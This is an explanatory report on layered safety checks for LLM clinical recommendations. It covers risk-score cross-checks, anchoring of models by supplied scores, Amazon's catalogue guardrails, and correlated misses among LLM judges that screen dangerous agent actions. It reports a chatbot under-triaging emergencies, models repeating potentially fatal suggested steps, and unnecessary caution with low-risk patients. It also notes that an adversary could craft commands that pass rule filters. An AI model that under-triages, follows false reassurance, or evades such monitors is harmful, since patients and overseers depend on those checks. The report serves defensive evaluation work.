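A risk level that the generator itself assigns is not an upstream estimate, because if the model misreads the case, the same mistake can lower both the stated risk and the urgency of the advice, so the two still agree. Clinically insignificant details can also change the model's score. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026), language models scored patients' risk of hospitalization in 44,000 simulations, and adding such details shifted the scores in nearly all settings. A points system such as HAS-BLED has no inputs for those details, so they cannot change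 its result.

A drug catalogue contains reference data about a medicine, such as its form and how people take it, which are the same for every patient. Comparing an answer with the catalogue can catch an instruction to rub a tablet on the skin, but it cannot show that ibuprofen is more dangerous for this woman than for her neighbour.

### Risk bands and mismatch rules

A score is a number and a recommendation is an action, so the pipeline needs a way to compare them. Developers divide the score into bands, and clinicians decide which actions each band permits. If a higher number means a more cautious action, each band has a least cautious action it permits, m, and a most cautious action that clinicians would expect, M. For a recommendation with caution level a, the mismatch rule is:

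a < m: less cautious than the estimate, so escalate

m ≤ a ≤ M: consistent with the estimate, so release

a > M: more cautious than the estimate, so release with a note

The HEART score for emergency patients with chest pain gives up to two points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The bands in the table come from a study of clinical calculators in *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026). The actions and the handling are invented.

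| HEART score | Risk band | Generator recommends discharge (1) | Generator recommends observation and repeat tests (2) | Generator recommends admission (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Low | Release | Release | Release with a note |
| 4–6 | Moderate | Escalate | Release | Release with a note |
| 7–10 | High | Escalate | Escalate | Release |

If the generator recommends discharge for a man with a score of 5, the pipeline holds the recommendation until a doctor reviews it. If the generator recommends admission for a man with a score of 2, the pipeline sends the recommendation with a note that his score is low.

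The rule treats the two directions differently because a wrong discharge can kill someone, while an unnecessary admission mostly wastes money and a bed. A cautious recommendation may also be justified by something the score leaves out, such as the woman's kidney disease. The pipeline should never make a recommendation less cautious just to match the estimate. Developers should still count these mismatches, though, because a system that admits nearly everyone will fill the hospital.

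The more cautious action is not always obvious. Stopping warfarin would lower the woman's bleeding risk, but she takes the drug to prevent a stroke. A rule that uses only a bleeding score would treat advice to stop as safe.

When the recommendation is a drug, the pipeline also has to include that drug's effect on the patient's risk. The woman's bleeding risk was under the invented limit until the formula included the ibuprofen, so a check that used only her existing risk would have released the recommendation.

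Sorting the generator's text into an action can also go wrong. "Go home, but come back tonight for another blood test" could count as discharge or as observation, and in the moderate band that choice determines whether a doctor sees the case. The cross-check also misses errors within a band, such as sending home a patient with a score of 3 who needed observation.

### Under-triage in a consumer chatbot

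The most serious error this check targets is under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service for this error in January 2026, days after its launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results.

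The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care such as poor insurance, and whether the patient repeated a misleading opinion, such as a friend's assurance that the symptoms were nothing serious. Three physicians set the correct answer on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department.

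In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies with one correct answer, or 52 percent, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. An asthma attack scenario accounted for 28 of these, and a scenario involving diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot did not under-triage the patient in any of 128 responses. Pooling the two tests would lower the rate to 17 percent, so the 52 percent figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

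The chatbot often identified the danger and then dismissed it. In one answer about asthma, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A fixed score adds points for an abnormal reading no matter how reassuring the rest of the case is.

However, a score based on vital signs or blood tests could not have been calculated for 15 of the 33 under-triaged responses, because they were to the version of the asthma case that gave only symptoms. Even when those measurements are available, a score calculated at one moment can miss that a patient is getting worse, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think the chatbot failed for this reason. The five ketoacidosis errors would have been easier to catch because the chatbot had correctly identified the condition. A rule that always puts ketoacidosis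 in the emergency band would have stopped all five.

The service's own safeguard, a banner with a crisis line number, appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For a man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also gave normal laboratory results. If a nurse had recorded a risk category from the man's own words, it would have been the same in both versions.

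The chatbot was too cautious in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, but it usually recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. The mismatch rule would add a note to such advice without delaying it.

Results for emergencies are better in other tests. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the correct level 89 percent of the time and generally recognised patients who needed immediate emergency care. Those patients made up half of the 50 vignettes, so sending everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

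### Showing or withholding the score

A match between the recommendation and the estimate counts as evidence only if the generator reached its answer without seeing the score. Suppose an estimate puts ten patients in too low a risk band, and the generator on its own would recommend suitably urgent care for eight of them. Under the mismatch rule, all eight get the right advice. If seeing the low scores changes the generator's recommendation for four of the eight, those four get worse advice, and the pipeline records that both methods agreed.

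Language models move their scores towards an earlier score included in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

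In a closer look at selected models and tasks, adding a failing score changed the results much more than raising or lowering that score did, so the models were not simply repeating the number. The prompt also stated how many attempts there had been, which may have had its own effect.

In a second experiment, the models chose between categories, which is closer to assigning a risk band. When the prompt contained a wrong earlier label, the models switched to it in 10 percent of the cases they had previously judged correctly. The label also prevented 48 percent of the corrections they would otherwise have made. In the scoring task, neither a warning to disregard the earlier result nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift.

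A false reassurance may do more damage than a false alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found this in software security, where language models audited program functions using notes from an analysis tool, some of which were fabricated. A false note that a safety check was in place lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false note that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

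The models in that study could test each note against the code. A generator that receives a risk score without the inputs behind it can't check the score this way, so a wrongly low score could be even harder for it to reject. Liu and Gao got better results by checking each note in a separate call and showing the auditor which ones had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could have been due to chance.

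There is also a case for showing the model the estimate, because a correct one can improve its answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published medical cases to 21 configurations of eight models. Each model worked on a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning, with instructions to do its own analysis. After reading an expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's next steps matched the clinician's rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent.

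When the clinician's reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 percentage points less often. The misleading versions also included harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of those that reviewers considered potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11 percent. Signalling that the clinician was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way and kept the benefit of good advice.

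For a cross-check, these results favour withholding the score until the pipeline has stored the generator's answer. The generator should still receive the facts behind the score. In the ChatGPT Health test, adding vital signs and other findings raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, although it did not help with emergencies. Developers also have to check the patient's notes for the score, since a doctor may have written "HEART 2, low risk" there. If the answer and the score disagree, the pipeline can show the generator the score and ask it to reconsider, but a later match is no longer an independent check.

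### A catalogue check at Amazon Pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy has deployed a related check that uses a medication catalogue instead of a patient's risk. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MEDIC, which turns a prescriber's instructions into standard wording such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". A technician can accept or edit the suggestion, and a pharmacist verifies the result.

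A small language model extracts the parts of the instruction, including the verb, dose, route and frequency. The system then applies five guardrails in order and makes no suggestion if any of them fails:

1. No extracted part may conflict with the catalogue. The verb "apply" conflicts with a tablet, for example.
2. Each part must have only one value.
3. A dose must come with a verb if the drug requires one.
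4. The instruction must include a frequency.
5. A tablet or capsule must have a dose.

The guardrails stopped about 20 percent of suggestions. Amazon rounded that figure to the nearest 20 percent for confidentiality, so the real share could be between 10 and 30 percent.

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with a model they had trained on 1.5 million past instructions, which had no such guardrails. They counted near-misses, which are pharmacy errors that staff catch and correct before the medicine reaches the patient. On 1,200 past prescriptions, the other model's suggestions would have led to 1.51 times as many near-misses as MEDIC's. But on the prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the other model's would have led to 0.58 times as many as MEDIC's.

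MEDIC's advantage therefore came from the difficult cases in which it stopped. The other model's confidence scores were misleadingly high in those cases, so an uncertainty tag could not have replaced stopping. The comparison leaves out the mistakes technicians may make when MEDIC stops and they have to write the instruction without help.

After Amazon deployed MEDIC, near-misses involving directions fell by 33 percent compared with the previous system. This before-and-after comparison covers the whole system, so it does not isolate the effect of the catalogue check. Other changes at the pharmacy could also have contributed. Near-misses also exclude any errors that staff failed to catch.

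None of the five guardrails uses the patient's medical history, so they could not have caught the ibuprofen recommendation.

### Estimates of the wrong outcome

If an earlier risk estimate is wrong, a cross-check against it can be wrong too. The most discussed example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

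*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 percent) and still raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. About one alert in eight was correct. A mismatch rule that relied on these alerts could have caught under-triage in at most a third of the patients with sepsis.

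Part of the problem was the outcome Epic trained the model to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article about the study, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, and clinicians sometimes miss it. Such an estimate is least useful when everyone has overlooked the patient and a cross-check is most needed.

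Past decisions can distort an estimate even if the records are accurate. Suppose 100 patients have similar records, and 80 of them received extra care. Eight of those 80 ended up in hospital, as did eight of the 20 who received no extra care. A model trained on all 100 would put the risk at 16 percent. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, the risk without extra care is 40 percent, and checking a recommendation not to give extra care requires that figure. If the pipeline used the 16 percent estimate, it could release that recommendation to a patient who needs help.

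Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, write these quantities as

E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for people with features X

E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome for the same people if nobody intervened

One remedy is to train only on people who received no intervention. This works if people with the same recorded features would have had the same average outcome without the intervention, whether or not they received it. If nurses gave extra care to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the untreated patients would be healthier than treated patients with the same records, and the estimate would still be too low.

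The same problem arises outside medicine. Child-welfare hotline workers decide which reports to investigate, and a family that is investigated and receives services may be reported less often afterwards. A model trained on every past case can rate similar families as low risk. If an AI system recommends closing a new case without an investigation, that estimate will support the recommendation.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models avoid this mistake when they write the code for a risk model. They gave 11 models tasks in child welfare, healthcare and job training. Without guidance, the six older models never used a suitable method in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, used one in 23 percent of child-welfare responses, 2 percent of healthcare responses and 78 percent of job-training responses. The newer models often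 mentioned the problem without solving it, as in 57 percent of their child-welfare responses. A plain description of how the decision affects the outcome raised the newer models' success rate to at least 99 percent in every field.

### Missing inputs

Software that calculates a risk score often treats a missing finding as normal. Vera Zúñiga measured the effect using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six calculators, including HEART. A language model read each patient's notes, and ordinary code calculated the score. Treating missing findings as normal put 8.5 percent of patients in too low a risk category.

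The alternative is to keep "unknown" separate from "absent" and calculate every score that is still possible. A patient with two documented HEART points and no troponin result could score from 2 to 4, which spans the low and moderate bands, so the system requests the result. A patient with no documented points could reach only 2, which stays in the low band, so no request is necessary. This method put only 0.1 percent of patients in too low a category.

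If the missing result is unavailable, the pipeline can use the highest band that is still possible. A recommendation to discharge the patient with two points would then go to a doctor. This also leads to more unnecessary caution. When a simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, this approach put about 10 to 13 percent of patients in too high a category.

Gaps like this are common in real records. Among 584 published case reports, only 52 percent contained enough information to determine the patient's category, and for HEART the figure was 13 percent. The synthetic notes were tidier than real ones, so real error rates are probably higher than those above. Asking for missing findings helps only if the software can detect that they are missing, and it could not detect the lost warfarin entry.

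### Drift and transfer between hospitals

A risk estimate may no longer suit a hospital's patients after the mix of patients changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first local case to 21 percent three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43 percent even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase was reasonable because the remaining patients were sicker. Even so, a mismatch rule with fixed bands would have compared many more recommendations with a high-risk estimate.

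Performance also varies between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the original Epic model that range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and obtained an average of 0.65. Almost all of the variation reflected real differences between sites.

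Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that it outperformed the original at all four. The table shows the new version's results when each system set the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

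| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Correct alerts | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

All four had adjusted the model to their own patients, yet they needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases. The last column shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the score at that stage, so a cross-check would have had no reliable estimate for these patients.

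The share of correct alerts also limits how useful a mismatch can be. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts are correct, as at Emory, and the generator recommends urgent care for 20 of those 25 patients and routine care for 60 of the 75 patients without sepsis. The mismatch rule flags five dangerous recommendations and 60 acceptable ones, so about 8 percent of its flags are correct. If a better generator missed only one of the 25 patients with sepsis and recommended routine care for 70 of the 75 without it, only one flag in 71 would be correct.

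## Whether the layers fail independently

Every kind of layer described so far misses some harmful recommendations. The usual argument for stacking several of them is that a harmful recommendation gets through only if every layer misses it. If three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful recommendations, multiplying their miss rates gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

The joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through, is one in a thousand. That is a hundred times lower than the miss rate of any layer alone.

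The multiplication supports a claim of safety only if four premises hold:

1. The developer knows each layer's miss rate for the cases it will meet in use.
2. Misses are independent, so a harmful recommendation that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. A flag from any layer stops the recommendation.
4. The false alarms from all the layers together are affordable.

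### Rules and judges on the same actions

The most direct test of independence comes from outside medicine. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran five layers on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database or posting a password in public. The correct verdict was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. One layer searched the text of each action using 174 pattern rules. The other four were LLM judges: GPT-5.5 and the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The study counted a miss when a layer allowed a dangerous action or only warned about it.

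| Layers | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules and Opus together let through close to the number of dangerous actions predicted if they failed independently, but the two judges, Haiku and Opus, let through nearly five times as many as predicted. Haiku missed 49 percent of the actions that Opus missed, compared with 10.5 percent of all dangerous actions. The rules missed 12 percent of the actions that Opus missed, about the same as their overall rate.

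For any two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is

P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two layers miss exactly the same cases. For Haiku and Opus, φ is about 0.43. For the rules and Opus, it is about −0.02.

### Counting independent layers

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of layers, by working out how many independent layers would produce the observed joint miss rate. If n independent layers each miss a share g of the dangerous cases, they all miss a share P = gⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

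n = ln P / ln g

When two layers have different miss rates, g is their geometric mean, √(p₁p₂). Independent layers then have P = p₁p₂ = g², so n is exactly 2. For Haiku and Opus,

n = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = −2.961 / −2.250 ≈ 1.32

On this scale, the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. The rules and Opus together scored 2.06, above 2 because they shared slightly fewer misses than independent layers would, a difference that could easily be chance.

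The rules paired with a single judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13, while pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57. All four judges together scored 1.79, less than two independent layers would score. Using judges from different companies helped only a little. When Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges, the scores were 1.31 to 1.43, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

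The lowest possible score depends on the miss rates, because two layers can't jointly miss more cases than the better one misses alone. If both miss equally often, complete overlap gives a score of 1. But Yang also tried a blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7 percent of the dangerous actions. The pair of blocklist and judge would score at least 1.83 even if the blocklist caught nothing that the judge missed, so the actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are weak evidence of independence.

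The evidence for the main rule layer is also limited. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The data are compatible with the odds of GPT-5.5 missing a case falling to a third, or rising tenfold, when the rules miss it. Yang also built the rule system, and the test cases came from the same project. On 558 risky code snippets from another team, every layer missed most of the dangerous cases, and the rules paired with a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

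None of these tests included an adversary who adapted to the layers. Someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, and then only has to get past the judge. The 1.3 percent figure comes from a fixed set of cases and is not an upper bound on how often such a person could succeed.

### Miss rates on unfamiliar cases

The rules missed 13.4 percent of dangerous actions on average, but the rate varied widely between test sets. They missed about 6 percent in each of the two sets that the project had used to tune or extend them, and 52.9 percent (46 of 87) in a third set, which covered cloud services, databases and other areas that the rules did not target.

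A developer who measured a 6 percent miss rate on familiar cases and added a judge that misses 10 percent would predict a joint miss rate of 0.6 percent. On the unfamiliar cases, the same multiplication gives 5.3 percent, even if the two layers are independent and the judge still misses only 10 percent.

The judges' miss rates also changed between versions and between runs. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. In an earlier run under different conditions, a model recorded as Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 and raised 6 false alarms on the 379 acceptable actions, compared with 76 false alarms in the later run. During the main test, the service used Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5, and in 36 of those 50 batches only a field in the call record showed the change. The overlap in misses varied much less. In all of these runs, pairs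 of judges shared many misses, while the rules and judges shared few.

In medicine, some of these rates are unknown. Khosravi and colleagues found far fewer completed fields in real patients' records than in the invented profiles they had used to train their prescription filters, so they had no real cases for testing some kinds of risk.

### What one more layer catches

A layer's standalone accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. In Yang's study, the three Claude judges together let through 26 dangerous actions, or 32 if escalating an action to a human counts as a miss. The table shows how many of these each candidate for a fourth layer would have caught. Where two figures appear, the first counts an escalation as a catch and the second as a miss.

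| Added layer | Missed alone | Newly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 13.4% / 13.9% | 22 of 26 / 28 of 32 |
| Pattern rules plus extra cloud rules | 10.0% / 11.1% | 22 of 26 / 28 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4% / 9.8% | 21 of 26 / 13 of 32 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 of 26 / 2 of 32 |

GPT-5.5 had a lower miss rate than the rules on either count, but it caught fewer of the actions that the other judges had missed. The extra cloud rules lowered the rule layer's miss rate but not the whole stack's. On the unfamiliar set, they caught as many as 17 more dangerous actions, but the four judges had already caught all of them.

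This was one package of rules, tested mostly on one set of cases, so other improvements may add more. The test still shows why a developer should test a new layer on the cases that the existing layers miss, instead of choosing the layer with the best overall accuracy.

The results in the table also depend on what happens after an action is flagged. GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review, which prevents an action only if a reviewer is available and stops it. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reported every result twice, once counting these flags as catches and once counting them as misses.

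Yang says that this choice reversed five conclusions, and that counting escalations as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. The conclusions concerned GPT-5.5's accuracy, how strongly its misses correlated with those of other judges, the advantage of pairing rules with a judge, the value of a fourth judge and the benefit of a second vendor. Some of these conclusions changed only in degree. For example, the apparent benefit of a second vendor shrank by about half.

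The assumption that any flag stops the recommendation also fails when a filter only records violations or a patient ignores a warning note, so a developer can't count those flags as catches.

### Programs that failed together

Layers can miss the same cases because of common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines as multiple components failing from shared root causes.

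A well-known software experiment from 1986 tested whether separate development prevents this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson studied N-version programming, in which a system runs several separately written programs and takes the majority answer. They had 27 students at two US universities each write a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

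The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The reported statistics imply that this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because the arithmetic had limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Programs from both universities shared faults, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

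Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small application and did not claim that redundancy is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

AI-written programs have the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

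Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs with a majority vote. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all single-program failures, and voting removed the errors that only it made. Voting could not remove a fault that two of the three programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped much more than using different programming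 languages or prompts.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers can describe a common cause with a single number, the beta factor. It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting its whole group. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) splits a component's failure probability, Q, as follows:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here (1 − β)Q is the probability that the component fails by itself, and βQ is the probability that the whole group fails together. For two equally reliable layers, the joint miss rate is then

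P = ((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2 percent, which gives a β of about 0.46. Under this model, adding more layers of the same kind could never bring the joint miss rate below βQ, or about 4.9 percent. Adding Sonnet, the third Claude judge, cut the joint misses only from 29 to 26, or 4.6 percent.

The formula is crude because it assumes components are equally reliable and a common cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's plant models use a more detailed method that allows for partial failures of a group. GPT-5.5 caught some of the actions that all three Claude judges missed, so it did not share all of their failures.

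The handbook lists several factors that can make components fail together, including shared design, environment and maintenance, and notes that components from different manufacturers can still have the same design. Even deliberately varied equipment can share a part. In 1998, pump packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven pumps of one system at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The layers of a recommendation pipeline can similarly share training data, missing inputs or hard cases.

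### Shared training data

Models that learned from similar text may have learned the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

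n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. However many judges join the panel, this number can't exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6, unless the average correlation falls.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independence predicts fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because the test deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. The number of votes is also a different measure from Yang's number of layers, because a panel can be wrong when only a majority errs, while a stack fails only when every layer does.

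Using models from different families seems to make their errors somewhat more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, estimated that its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Earlier work similarly found that a second model avoids many, but not all, of the first model's self-consistent errors.

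In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers to each medical exam question from one small model. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model to answer again. Across their tests, the model abandoned wrong answers 14 to 27 percent of the time and correct ones 3 to 6 percent of the time. Outside evidence therefore helped expose shared errors, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

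### Shared missing inputs

The lost warfarin entry is a different kind of common cause because it can make layers fail together even when they use completely different methods. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous painkiller recommendations when the patient's record is complete. Suppose also that in 5 percent of dangerous cases, the record omits an anticoagulant such as warfarin, and all three layers miss the danger.

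Each layer then has an overall miss rate of 0.95 × 10% + 5%, or 14.5 percent. Multiplying that rate by itself three times predicts a joint miss rate of 0.3 percent. The actual rate is

0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1 percent, about 17 times the prediction. More layers that read the same record could never lower it below 5 percent.

Yang's test could not reveal this problem because every layer received the full text of the action. Rules and judges that appear independent in that test could still fail together in a clinic where both rely on the same incomplete record.

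### Hard cases and shared flaws

Some cases are simply hard for every layer. Suppose two judges each miss 5 percent of ordinary dangerous cases and 60 percent of hard ones, and one dangerous case in ten is hard. Within each group, their misses are independent. Each judge's overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105

or 10.5 percent, the same as for Haiku and Opus. The joint miss rate is

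0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percent, far above the 1.1 percent that multiplication predicts. Varying difficulty alone could therefore produce much of the overlap between Haiku and Opus, even if the judges shared no particular flaw. Eckhardt and Lee made the same point about separately written programs in 1985.

The right remedy depends on why the judges miss the same cases. If they share a flaw from their training, a model trained differently might catch what they miss. If the cases are hard because the text leaves out a crucial fact, another model that reads the same text will probably miss them too.

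Yang tried to separate the two explanations by scoring how difficult each action was. For each pair of judges, the score was the share of layers outside the pair that missed the action. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54 or 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang counted escalations. When the score also included the rules, difficulty accounted for 32 or 48 percent.

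Neither version of the score can show whether the layers fail independently. If all the judges learned the same mistake, a score based on other judges can count that mistake as difficulty. Adding the rules does not solve this, because the rules' misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for judges.

Yang also tested whether judges share a weakness against disguised commands, such as encoded ones. Two judges were less likely to both miss a disguised command than to both miss another dangerous action of similar difficulty. Disguise is therefore unlikely to explain the overlap, although few of the joint misses involved disguised commands and the judges could share other flaws.

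Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed, without using models. In the main test, difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent votes, or 13.5 percent with a finer division of the items. One possible reason is that models and people find different items hard. Kohli and Yang studied different tasks and measured different gaps, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

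### How false alarms add up

False alarms accumulate because any layer can raise one. If each of n independent layers wrongly flags a share f of good recommendations, the share that at least one layer flags is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Three layers at 5 percent each flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, of good recommendations. Ten such layers would flag 40 percent.

Overlap between the layers' errors increases misses but reduces false alarms. The total false alarm rate would stay at 5 percent if the three layers always flagged the same good recommendations, and would be 15 percent, slightly more than under independence, if they never flagged the same ones.

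In the earlier example with 100 harmful recommendations among 10,000, one layer caught 90 of them and raised 495 false alarms, so about 15 percent of its flags were correct. Three independent layers like it would catch nearly all of the harmful recommendations but raise about 1,412 false alarms, so fewer than 7 percent of the flags would be correct. If the layers' misses had a beta factor of 0.5, about five harmful recommendations would still get through, and the number of false alarms would be the same.

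To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5 percent, each of the three layers could flag no more than about 1.7 percent of good recommendations. Changing the thresholds to meet that limit would raise each layer's miss rate, so the figures in the original multiplication would no longer apply.

Adding up the false-refusal rates of single layers can also understate the rate for the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured a false-refusal rate of 0.83 for a stack of safeguards whose single-layer rates implied 0.60.

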